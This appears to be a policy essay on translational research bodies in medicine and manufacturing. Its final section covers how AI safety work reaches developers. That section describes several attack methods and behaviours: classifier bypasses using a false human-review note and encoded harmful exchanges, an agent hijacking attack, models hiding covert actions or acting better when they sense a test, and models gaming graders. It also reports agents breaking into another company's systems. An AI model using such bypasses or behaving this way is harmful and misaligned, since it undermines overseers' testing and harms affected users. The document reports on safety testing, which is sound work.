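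Two months later, the UK government's business department published its own *Catapult Network Review* (2021), which found that the centres played an important role in research and development. In response, the Catapult Network (2021) reported more than 14,000 collaborations with industry and 5,000 with academics, and said it had supported over 8,000 small and medium-sized companies. These are counts of activity, the kind of measure that Ernst & Young had criticized, and they have the same weakness as NCATS's count of INDs. DSIT published the *2023 Update to the 'Catapult Network Review'* in September 2023.

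### Matching funds in Manufacturing USA

The US Defense Department set up a pilot institute for 3-D printing, now called America Makes, in 2012. A January 2013 White House plan proposed a network of such institutes, each to become self-sustaining within five to seven years. Congress created the programme in 2014, and the law listed among its purposes a stable business model "without the need for long-term federal funding". By December 2024 there were 17 institutes, nine sponsored by the Defense Department, seven by the Energy Department and one by the Commerce Department.

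Companies, universities and others join an institute and pay annual dues. The sponsoring department provides core funding, which the institute normally has to at least match with money from non-federal sources. NASA officials told GAO in 2019 that they couldn't afford to sponsor an institute because it would mean committing $70 million over five years.

Members can contribute equipment, staff time or software towards the match instead of cash. One institute reported software licences worth $30.2 million, according to GAO's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), a later report in the same series. Issuing an extra licence costs a software company almost nothing and may win it future customers. These contributions are useful and show that companies are interested, but an institute can't pay its staff with them when the core funding ends. States can also supply the match, so an institute can meet the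 requirement with little money from its members.

### One member's plastic

An institute typically asks its members for project proposals, selects some, and helps pay for the work. The members do most of the research themselves because the institutes have few technical staff and little production equipment.

One small or medium-sized member of America Makes worked on a plastic for printing replacement parts for military aircraft. Suppliers can't use a new material on an aircraft just because it works in their own tests. The owner told GAO that the company's research through the institute led the industry to qualify and accept the plastic, and that the company now prints parts with it. This gave the armed forces another source of spare parts.

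Once the industry has accepted a plastic, other companies may be able to use it too, so there is a case for public money. But GAO's account comes from the owner and doesn't show whether the company would have done the work without America Makes.

A project at NIIMBL, the Commerce Department's institute for making biological medicines, depended more clearly on the institute's members. An academic wanted to preserve vaccines faster and with less energy but could not easily get vaccine material to test. A large drug company that also belonged to NIIMBL supplied it. The work led to a patent and a start-up, the method's first user, which raised venture capital in 2023. Vaccine makers may still decide against the method.

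### When the core funding ran out

In 2019 all 14 institutes then in the network told GAO that losing their core funding would affect their operations. All had done some planning for the loss, but only seven plans projected future costs and income, and only five set financial targets for the years afterwards. The sponsoring departments had no criteria for judging whether an institute could survive, but they had developed some by December 2021, when GAO reviewed the programme again.

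Congress changed the law in 2019 to let the Commerce and Energy Departments renew core funding after a review. But the Energy Department had not planned on renewals and had no process for them until July 2022. Some of its institutes ran out of core funding in the meantime.

PowerAmerica, which works on more efficient power electronics, had spent its core funding by April 2021 and didn't get a final new award until late 2024. It used its reserves to keep existing projects going and cut its staff from 12 to four. Its project spending fell from $19 million in 2019 to under $4 million in 2023. Its members did not pay enough to keep the programme at its old size, although they had not been disappointed with the research. One large company told GAO that the work had helped it halve the size of some electronic components in its next off-road vehicles.

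The institute for composite materials, IACMI, had no award for more than a year from June 2022. It did better because it still had about $20 million of its original core funding and had found other money, but it also cut back its projects. LIFT, a Defense Department institute for lightweight materials, had a one-year gap in core funding, which the department partly filled with other defence money. GAO describes no case in which members' payments replaced the core funding.

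These gaps were an imperfect test of whether the institutes could support themselves. The law already allowed renewals when the gaps began, so institutes and their members both had reason to wait for new federal money before raising dues or paying more. The Energy Department was also reorganizing and short of staff, and it had not intended to leave its institutes without funding for so long.

### What members paid

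The table shows GAO's figures for all 17 institutes for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, excluding gifts in kind. The totals and percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Millions of 2023 dollars | Commerce (1 institute) | Defense (9) | Energy (7) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core funding | 46 | 418 | 151 | 615 |
| Other federal money | 105 | 1,054 | 24 | 1,183 |
| Members' dues and other payments | 31 | 61 | 55 | 147 |
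| States, foundations, sales of services and other sources | 37 | 123 | 34 | 193 |
| Members' share of the total | 14% | 4% | 21% | 7% |

Members provided about 7% of the money and the federal government 84%. (GAO's separate yearly totals add up to about $2.45 billion, more than the $2.14 billion here. On that basis the members' share would be 6%.)

Dues alone came to $95 million, or roughly $7,000 a year for each membership. Each member would have had to pay about $47,000 more a year to replace the core funding. Some large manufacturers could afford that, but nearly half of the members are small or medium-sized businesses and almost a quarter are universities and colleges. Seven institutes had instead made membership cheaper to attract and keep members. Memberships rose by more than 40% over these years, so companies evidently thought the institutes were worth joining at the existing price.

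Most institutes reduced the share of their income that came from core funding, but much of the new money was also federal, so the reduction overstates their progress towards independence. At the Defense Department's institutes, federal money other than core funding rose from 32% of income in 2019 to 83% in 2023. Part of the rise came from a payment of more than $350 million to BioMADE, an institute for industrial biotechnology. Without it, the share would still have been about two-thirds.

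This money can change what an institute does. A member of one institute told GAO that research projects had shifted from longer-term problems chosen by industry to short, separate tasks for the Defense Department, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students. GAO interviewed only 22 members, so this may not be typical, but it resembles the pressure that Fraunhofer's clients put on its institutes. Here the client was another part of the same government that had set up the institutes.

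Members had good reason not to pay for all of the research, since their rivals could use the results. Several said they valued the institutes as neutral places where competitors could work together. A few said their companies would not have paid the full cost of the research alone, or might not have shared the results if they had. The High Value Manufacturing Catapult earned far more from industry, but a company that pays for contract work on its own problem doesn't usually have to share the benefit with competitors.

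Neither programme provides an example of a centre funded mainly by its members' payments for shared research. The institutes were young, and Fraunhofer also earned little from companies in its early decades. But five to seven years was clearly too short for the institutes to reach that point, and Fraunhofer still gets core funding after more than 70 years.

### Renewals and a cancellation

In practice the government gave up on the original plan. By December 2024, the departments had renewed 12 of the 14 institutes that existed in 2019 and were working on a thirteenth. The exception was REMADE, which works on recycling materials. The Energy Department said it would not renew REMADE's award after 2026 because the department's work in this field had changed and an institute was no longer the best way to pursue it. The programme's strategic plan of October 2024 also replaced the goal of making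 institutes financially sustainable with a goal of building long-term support in their communities.

Core funding can also end much sooner than planned. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded $285 million to SMART USA, a new institute that would use detailed computer models to improve the design and manufacture of computer chips. Other contributions brought the planned investment to more than $1 billion. On 10 December SMART USA learned that the department was ending the award "for convenience", according to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled for Durham-based Smart USA* (2025). NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2024), updated that month, confirms the termination.

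The institute had attracted more than 100 partners by then. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two senior Democrats on the House science committee, wrote to the agency that few companies would want a partner that "cancels its obligations on a whim". They also said the agency now seemed to prefer funding research in return for shares and intellectual property, which might suit start-ups but put off large chip companies. They were political opponents of the administration, but their concern about partners is reasonable, because a company that commits staff and equipment to a five-year programme can lose much of the value of that investment if the government leaves in the first year.

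The National Academies committee called the five-year self-sustaining model flawed. It recommended long-term federal funding, renewable after regular performance reviews, and more money for pilot factories and technical staff. The committee held 30 public meetings and heard from 96 experts, but its task was to propose a future for the programme, and it did not estimate what the institutes had added so far. The reviews it recommends would need clear goals to measure institutes against. In 2019, GAO asked for such goals for the whole network, and the Commerce Department expects to finish testing a revised set of measures by 2027.

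## Objections to translational institutions, tested against the cases

Seven translational bodies in medicine and manufacturing differ a good deal in how they work, and in how much anyone knows about their effects.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Own technical work? | Who uses the result | Strongest evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTSA hubs | NIH | NIH reviewers choose hubs; committees at each hub choose pilot projects | Mostly services for other people's studies | Researchers, usually at the same university | Trial enrolment rose after the award, but not at matched institutions (Liu) |
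| NCATS laboratories | NIH | NCATS, after expert review | Yes, with contractors | Companies and researchers who continue development | A gene therapy restarted after its owner gave it away |
| Biomedical Research Centres | England's health department | A panel chooses centres, which choose their own projects | Yes | Doctors at the partner hospital, then other hospitals and companies | A modelled return that would be the same for any medical research |
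| EATRIS | Member countries, EU grants | Outside users, if an institute agrees | No, member institutes do it | Companies, charities, academic projects | Counts of users and services |
| Fraunhofer | Governments and companies | Clients, public funders and the institutes | Yes | Companies | Faster growth among client firms (Comin and colleagues) |
| Catapults | UK government and companies | Each centre, with its clients | Yes | Mostly companies | One centre's income from industry |
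| Manufacturing USA | Federal departments, states, members | Institutes, from members' proposals | Little | Members and the Defense Department | Members' own accounts |

Only the hubs and Fraunhofer have been studied with a comparison group, partly because the necessary records happened to exist already. So a weak entry in the last column may mean only that nobody collected the right data.

### A general body adds a layer

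Translation is arguably best left to people who know one disease or one product, and a general institution only adds a committee that hinders them. Ivacaftor fits this view, since a charity concerned with a single disease backed the company, shared laboratory tests and ran the patient registry. Azoulay, Heggeness and Kao (2020), in *Medical Research and Health Care Finance*, give a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Translational research typically requires knowledge of molecular biology, genetics and one branch of clinical medicine, and much of it falls to doctors who split their time between patients and research. An agency that covers thousands of diseases can't employ such people for each one.

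Many obstacles, such as ethics reviews and contracts for trials at several hospitals, have little to do with any particular disease, and a charity for one disease has little reason to fix them for everyone.

NCATS's gene therapy projects show how disease specialists and a translational institution can divide the work. Paul Hwu in Taiwan and Charles Venditti at the NIH knew the diseases, and NCATS had experience with toxicity studies, manufacturing and the FDA's requirements. A specialist in one rare disease may need that experience only once or twice in a career.

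Fraunhofer as a whole is general, but each of its institutes specializes. The Future Cities Catapult was organized around a theme instead of an industry, and it struggled to find customers. EATRIS's office comes closest to being purely an intermediary, and few companies use its matchmaking service.

So the objection has force against a general body that picks projects in fields where it has no experts, but is much weaker against one that supplies the same service to many specialists. Both judgements rest on a few examples.

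### Drugs don't follow a straight line

Azoulay and colleagues quote the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who called the textbook model of drug development "economically naïve and simplistic in the extreme". In that model, laboratory scientists find a molecule that blocks a disease process, test it in animals and hand it to doctors for trials.

Many cases in the history of drugs support Rosenberg. Doctors treating tuberculosis noticed that one compound made patients so euphoric that they stopped taking it. A related compound, iproniazid, became the first antidepressant, and the chemical theories of depression came afterwards. Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown started from their own patients with an inherited cholesterol disorder, traced it in the laboratory to missing receptors, and won the 1985 Nobel Prize. Their findings informed the development of statins. Doctors also find new uses for drugs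 already on sale, and users of medical devices have built prototypes of new devices.

If useful ideas often start in the clinic, an institution set up to move discoveries from the lab to the clinic will miss many of them. NCATS agrees that translation is "not linear", but that is harder to reflect in rules than in a diagram. Congress limits NCATS by trial phase, and Manufacturing USA's institutes work mainly on readiness levels 4 to 7. Both rules are based on projects moving through stages in order. But they are also meant to set the point where companies should start paying, which a funder needs even if research sometimes moves back to an earlier stage.

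In practice, the medical bodies have taken on projects that began at the clinical end of the research process. The CTSA programme supported work on omalizumab, an asthma drug that now treats food allergies, and a father's enquiry started one of the drug-repurposing projects that EATRIS coordinates.

The history matters more for deciding where to put an institution. Azoulay and colleagues place translational research in "Pasteur's quadrant", Donald Stokes's term for work that both advances understanding and serves a practical purpose. They argue that this research is very hard to do outside an academic medical centre, which combines a medical school, a hospital and laboratories. That favours the CTSA hubs and the English centres over a separate national laboratory, at least for finding new ideas. It matters less for NCATS's work on stalled candidates, where the idea already exists and the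 remaining tasks are toxicity tests and manufacturing. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly.

### Incentives matter more than institutions

Researchers and companies mostly follow their incentives, so a new institution that doesn't change those incentives may have little effect. Companies neglect drugs for early-stage cancer partly because long trials use up the patent term, which no institute can extend. Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened when Congress changed the incentives of hundreds of teaching hospitals at once.

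Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans over 65, pays teaching hospitals extra for training young doctors and for treating many poor patients. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 reduced these extra payments, and Medicare's payments for hospital stays fell by about 5% between 1998 and 2000. Medical centres had been using part of their patient income to support research, so their leaders warned that research would suffer.

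Some hospitals stood to lose much more than others. Azoulay and colleagues measured each hospital's exposure from its 1995 data:

exposure = (Medicare patients ÷ all patients) × (ln actual revenue − ln simulated revenue)

Patients are counted as discharges, and revenue is the average Medicare payment per discharge. Simulated revenue is what the hospital would have received per discharge in 1995 under the later rules. Suppose Medicare covers 40% of a hospital's patients and pays $8,000 for each, and the new rules would have paid $7,840. The exposure is 0.4 × ln(8,000 ÷ 7,840), or about 0.008. The actual average exposure was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0035. Using 1995 data excludes anything a hospital did in response to the cuts, such as training fewer doctors.

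The study then used difference-in-differences on 780 teaching hospitals from 1992 to 2007. Before the Act, NIH grant applications followed similar trends at more and less exposed hospitals. Afterwards, applications rose by about 6% at hospitals with above-median exposure, relative to the others, and funded grants rose too, so the warnings were wrong, at least about the overall direction.

The 6% refers to grants, not papers. The total number of publications barely changed, but the mix did:

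| Type of paper | Change for each 1% increase in exposure |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials | +0.069% |
| Other clinical research | +0.030% |
| Translational research | +0.024% |
| Laboratory research | No detectable change |

The matching figure for grant applications was 0.026%. The study counted a paper as translational if it was indexed under both a disease and a laboratory science term and didn't report a clinical trial. Highly cited and little-cited papers increased at about the same rate, so the hospitals were not simply publishing more weak work.

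Patients don't seem to have received worse care as a result. Azoulay and colleagues looked at survival 30 days after treatment for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, and hip or knee replacements, and found no consistent decline at the more exposed hospitals. They admit that this is a crude measure of quality.

The most likely explanation is that patient care became less profitable and grants became relatively more attractive, since they bring in overhead payments and often cover a researcher's salary. Most of the extra applications were for new projects, and the increase was largest among people who had started applying for NIH grants within the previous three years. This suggests that hospitals hired researchers who could bring in money, although the data can't show whether they did so or existing staff changed what they did.

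Timing also helped, because Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and hospitals that lost Medicare income could seek NIH grants instead. The doubling alone could have produced the result, since research-heavy hospitals were both more exposed to the cuts and better placed to win grants. When Azoulay and colleagues controlled for how much each hospital had published in 1990 and 1991, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The same cuts might have had a very different effect if NIH budgets had been flat.

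For the CTSA programme, this implies that medical centres can do more translational research without a translational institution if their finances give them a reason to. It also gives some reason to doubt a medical centre that says its research will collapse without a particular subsidy. Azoulay and colleagues make this point about Medicare's extra payments to teaching hospitals, and it applies in part to the CTSA hubs, whose core resources NCATS has promised to protect.

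But the study doesn't test the programme. Its data end a year after the first hubs opened, and it measures the loss of general hospital income, while hubs spend their money mostly on statisticians, trial staff and training. Hospitals also compete for NIH grants, so some of the gain at exposed hospitals may have been a loss to the others. Azoulay and colleagues say they can only speculate about how other kinds of financial shock would compare.

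*The rocky road to translational science* (2023) tests the CTSA awards themselves, and its results support the objection. Across 115 research universities, winning an award did not obviously lead to more translational science. Investigators who received direct CTSA support had already been doing more of it than others, and they didn't change their research significantly afterwards. However, the study defines translational science as basic science with translational features and measures it through publications, so it could miss other work by the hubs, such as helping clinical trials recruit patients.

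Incentives and institutions are also hard to separate. Fraunhofer's funding rule, which requires institutes to earn most of their income, is an incentive. At one of the American manufacturing institutes, Defense Department money reportedly moved work away from industry's long-term problems. The CTSA programme gives its hubs much weaker incentives, since a hub that passes review gets nearly the same money whether its plan is adequate or excellent.

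### The money comes from basic research

BioCentury reported in 2010 that academic groups raised this objection as soon as the NIH proposed NCATS, at a time of flat budgets. But NCATS's entire first budget equalled only about 3.5% of the NIH's spending on basic research, and nearly all of it went to existing programmes.

The objection is more serious if a dollar of ordinary research does more good, even for practical purposes. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* uses quirks in the NIH's peer review rules that give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. It finds that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more private-company patents. Companies evidently find and use a good deal of publicly funded research without a special body to bring it to them.

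Park and Vonortas's estimates imply about seven extra biomedical patents for every $10 million of CTSA money, more than the NIH study found. But the two figures can't show which use of the money is better, because Park and Vonortas counted every biomedical patent in a metropolitan area, while the NIH study tried to trace patents back to particular grants. Park and Vonortas's estimate is also very uncertain and may not be specific to medicine.

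Displacement is easier to see when budgets fall and one recipient is protected. In Germany, research organizations were spared cuts, and other programmes had to make most of those savings instead. The CTSA programme has its own line in the US budget, but not all of NCATS's smaller schemes do. In both countries, the programmes closest to the protected recipient are at least as exposed to cuts as basic research is. NCRR's shared laboratory services were in a similar position, having lost their institute when NCATS opened.

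Companies' payments to Fraunhofer don't come out of the science budget. Basic researchers therefore have less reason to object to a body that earns part of its income from users, though Fraunhofer still depends on governments for most of its money.

### A body with loose goals cannot fail

NCATS began with the aim of speeding up new treatments but had no numerical target. In *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?*, a 2016 opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis explain what can go wrong with such promises. They criticize fields of research and don't discuss translational institutions, but their argument applies to these too.

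The article examines eight popular ideas. Six come from a 1999 lecture in which Francis Collins, later the founder of NCATS, predicted what the Human Genome Project would do for medicine. For example, he expected a few DNA variants to explain most common diseases and gene therapy to treat many illnesses. The other two are stem cell therapy and electronic health records, and the US government had paid $34 billion in incentives for the latter by April 2016.

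Joyner and colleagues argue that none of this has had a measurable effect on mortality, illness or life expectancy in the United States. Common diseases turned out to involve hundreds or even tens of thousands of genetic variants. In one trial that matched cancer patients to drugs by their tumours' mutations, only 2.5% of those screened had so far been assigned a treatment. Yet about $15 billion of the $26 billion the NIH gave to outside researchers in 2016 was linked to search terms such as "gene" and "stem cells". That figure surely includes many studies that merely mention a gene, but it helps explain why scientists might feel they must stay in these fields. When results disappoint, supporters can always ask for more money and more complex measurements.

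Joyner and colleagues would not require basic science to promise results. For translational research that does, they want assessors with no ties to the funder or stake in the field to check regularly whether the results were delivered and what they cost. Funders would close programmes that underperform and help their scientists move elsewhere. The assessors would disregard papers, citations and prizes, which would rule out much of the evidence on the CTSA programme, including the high citation rates that Nehl and colleagues found for its trainees. Ioannidis (2016), in *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful*, makes the same distinction between blue-sky research, which is hard to judge by its practical effects, and clinical research, which ought to be useful.

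This is a reasonable standard for a body that asks for public money on the promise of practical results, but it is hard to decide what to measure and when. Joyner and colleagues want to see fewer deaths and less illness, but a treatment for a disease that affects 20 children a year will never show up in national mortality figures. They also noted that researchers had known the genetic defect behind sickle cell anaemia for 60 years without producing a targeted therapy. The FDA approved two gene therapies for the disease in December 2023, so ending that line of research in 2016 would have been premature.

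Assessors could instead use more immediate measures, such as how long a trial takes to open at all its hospitals or how many known toxic compounds a tissue chip detects, provided they chose them in advance.

The manufacturing programmes did have goals they could fail to meet, and many of their centres missed them. Three Catapults earned far less from companies than planned, and the British government acted only after an outside review. When the American institutes didn't become self-supporting, the US government renewed most of the awards and dropped the goal.

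The Commerce Department cancelled SMART USA within a year, before it had results to judge, and the NIH closed NCRR without pointing to any particular failure. Governments do end such bodies, but seldom because someone measured the results and found them poor. Even when clear goals make failure visible, someone has to be willing to act on it.

### Conditions that went with better results

No one has tested any of these conditions in an experiment, and the bodies that did well may have had other advantages. Even so, some conditions have much better support than others.

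The best evidence concerns sustained work with users on new technology. Comin and colleagues found that Fraunhofer's clients gained more from this kind of work. Their study covers many firms over many years, but there are doubts about its method and independence, so a replication by outside researchers would be very valuable.

There is also fairly good evidence that these bodies need lasting core funding to keep their size. Fraunhofer still gets it, and PowerAmerica shrank when its funding ran out. There is little evidence on whether they do more good with it.

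Translational centres seem to do better when their customers can judge the work and afford to pay for it, when they build on a centre that already has clients, and when their leaders have relevant business experience. But the evidence for all three comes largely from the 2017 review of the Catapults. The High Value Manufacturing Catapult had both good customers and existing centres, and with so few centres to compare, it's impossible to say which advantage mattered most.

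Several of the more convincing successes each dealt with one obstacle that many projects share: SMART IRB with ethics reviews, N3C with hospital records, and the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult with clean rooms. People use all three, which is encouraging, but there appears to be no published comparison of time or cost between projects that use them and similar projects that don't.

The last condition is that a company has visibly abandoned the work before public money goes in. The clearest case is the MMA gene therapy that Selecta gave away, but this is a single example, and the therapy's medical benefit is still unknown.

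## Organizations that could carry AI safety research to developers

Suppose a university researcher finds a training method that makes language models less likely to lie to users. If she publishes it, any frontier developer can use it without buying a licence or waiting for a regulator. The hard part is showing that it works on the largest models. She has probably tried it only on a small one, because training a frontier model takes equipment and code that only the developers have.

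An outside researcher's method can reach a developer in several ways. A researcher at the company may read her paper and test the idea, or the company may hire her. Outside testers may find that the company's model gives deceptive answers, which gives the company a reason to look for a remedy. She and the company can also run a joint project, with the company supplying the model and people who know how to train it. Developers also employ their own safety researchers, whose results don't have to be brought in from outside.

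Developers seldom publish exactly how they train their models, so the public can rarely tell what a company changed because of a paper or a hire. Most documented cases of such changes come from outside testing and joint projects.

### Finding a flaw and supplying a remedy

Testing a finished model is different from getting a new method into training. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which testers find problems, the developer fixes them, and more testing follows before the developer decides whether to release the model.

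A developer can choose how to respond to a test finding, but adopting an outside training method requires it to rebuild part of its training around that method. Suppose testers report that in 3% of trials, a model falsely claims to have run a program. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or change the product, and the testers don't need to know how to do any of these. If outside researchers instead offer a training method that cuts the rate to 0.5% on a small model, the developer has to adapt the method to its own training, pay for the computing time, and check that the model hasn't become worse at something customers want.

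Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the settings of the test. A fix that passes the original test may therefore fail in other settings.

### What government testers found in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of working with them.

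The clearest case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) involves ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

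UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or further training its classifiers (models that flag forbidden requests).

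Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that guard its Claude models. Testers found that a false note claiming a human had reviewed the material could get a request past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different forbidden requests, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole type of attack instead of blocking the one example.

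These changes are specific, and they are much easier to trace to the testers' work than a new treatment is to a CTSA hub. But nearly all of them were changes to the companies' products or to the filters around their models. The testers supplied attacks, and OpenAI describes training only classifiers.

The two institutes support the companies' accounts only in outline. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access. So only the companies report the one-day repair and Anthropic's restructuring. OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger,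 but gives no measurement. A simple measurement would be the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak before and after the fixes.

That figure exists for a later model, GPT-5.5. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in the model's safeguards against hacking after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI could not verify the final version before its public release. Because these safeguards covered a different subject, the result doesn't show whether the 2025 work lasted. But the case does show that a cycle of testing and fixing can end before the outside tester has verified the last fix, which leaves the developer's word as the only evidence that it works.

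Both institutes depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. CAISI made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

Besides testing particular models, UK AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which lets a university and a developer run the same test in the same way. They can therefore use it to share tests, but not remedies for the problems the tests find. The institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, gives grants to outside researchers who work on making AI systems behave as intended. The grants can lead to new methods, but a grant holder with a promising one, like the university researcher above, still needs a developer to try it.

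### Apollo Research and training against scheming

Apollo Research, a British evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. In September 2025 it published joint work with OpenAI that went beyond testing a finished model.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers built tests for covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to a task. OpenAI then trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. In the tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

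Part of that fall may come from the models recognizing possible tests rather than from a weaker tendency to act covertly. The trained models' outputs mentioned possible testing more often, and models behave better when they detect signs of a test. A model that has learned to spot tests could still act covertly when it detects none. OpenAI describes the method as being at an early stage.

This example of transfer is unusual because both parties have confirmed it and because the training method came from the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes the work, in which Apollo contributed tests and analysis of OpenAI's method. The experiment therefore shows an outside body helping a developer test one of its own methods. It doesn't show a company adopting an outside method, or establish that OpenAI trained a released model this way.

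In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by trying tasks and having an automatic grader score the results. Apollo Research says its later joint work with OpenAI found that, as this training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader appears to reward over what the user asked for. The finding concerns training itself, so a developer could act on it by changing how it grades. Apollo has also called for outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models.

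Funding constrained Apollo Research for some time. In its *18 Month Update* (2024), Apollo said it was still looking for long-term donors who would regularly commit at least a million dollars, and that its leaders were spending much of their time raising funds.

### METR and the developers' own risk reports

METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews what developers claim about the risks. It has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers.

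METR is no longer small. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it asked donors for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By the following August, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times that total, although donors may be spreading the money over several years.

METR also has better access to developers' models than most outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

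METR's clearest documented effects are on the companies' arguments and test methods. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. The report argued, among other things, that the model was unreliable on complex tasks and bad at hiding what it had done. METR reviewed the report, and both organizations revised their documents as a result. The same year, METR recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and published an account of how OpenAI followed up.

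These effects matter because a better argument or experiment can change what a company decides to release, but they fall far short of a new training method. METR also doesn't always persuade developers. In a review of a later Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but Anthropic had already published the report by then.

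### Sharing among companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organizations meant to use the results are its members, an advantage that EATRIS and the CTSA hubs lack. Its AI Safety Fund, set up in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and charities, pays outside researchers, mainly for work on evaluating models.

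The Forum has a role in what may be the best example of turning outside knowledge into a working safeguard. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier to recognize dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. A company has little way of knowing which questions are dangerous, and the agency can't simply publish a list of them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier is already running on conversations with Claude and, based on the company's own early data, seems to work well.

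Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers. This would test whether the Forum can spread knowledge beyond the company that helped produce it. The announcement is evidence of the plan, but it doesn't show that any other company adopted the approach.

Developers can also work together without an intermediary. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models in early summer 2025. The tests covered flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. An equally well-equipped rival tested each company's models, but these were again models that already existed.

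### Moving people

Two training programmes could carry research to developers by moving researchers there. MATS pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier developers. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers to spend several months on safety projects with Anthropic mentors, and some fellows join the company afterwards.

Having researchers move to developers may be the best way to transfer a training method, because much of what makes a method work never gets into the paper. A researcher who moves can try her idea on the developer's internal models, see why it fails at that scale, and change it. She can also ask the people who run training what they would adopt. An outside tester with six weeks of access to a finished model can do little of this.

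It is also the hardest route to document. A programme can count the alumni whom developers hired, but that doesn't show which ideas the alumni brought or whether the developers used them. Selection is a problem too, as it was for the CTSA programme's trainees. A more useful record would note, for each project, whether a developer tried the method, what happened, and whether any part of it was still in use a year later.

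### The embedded evaluators

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher investigated, with a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

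In an essay that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI published the subjects it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

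Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against this kind of commercial tie.

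Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, avoids that problem. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR employees may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far at the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

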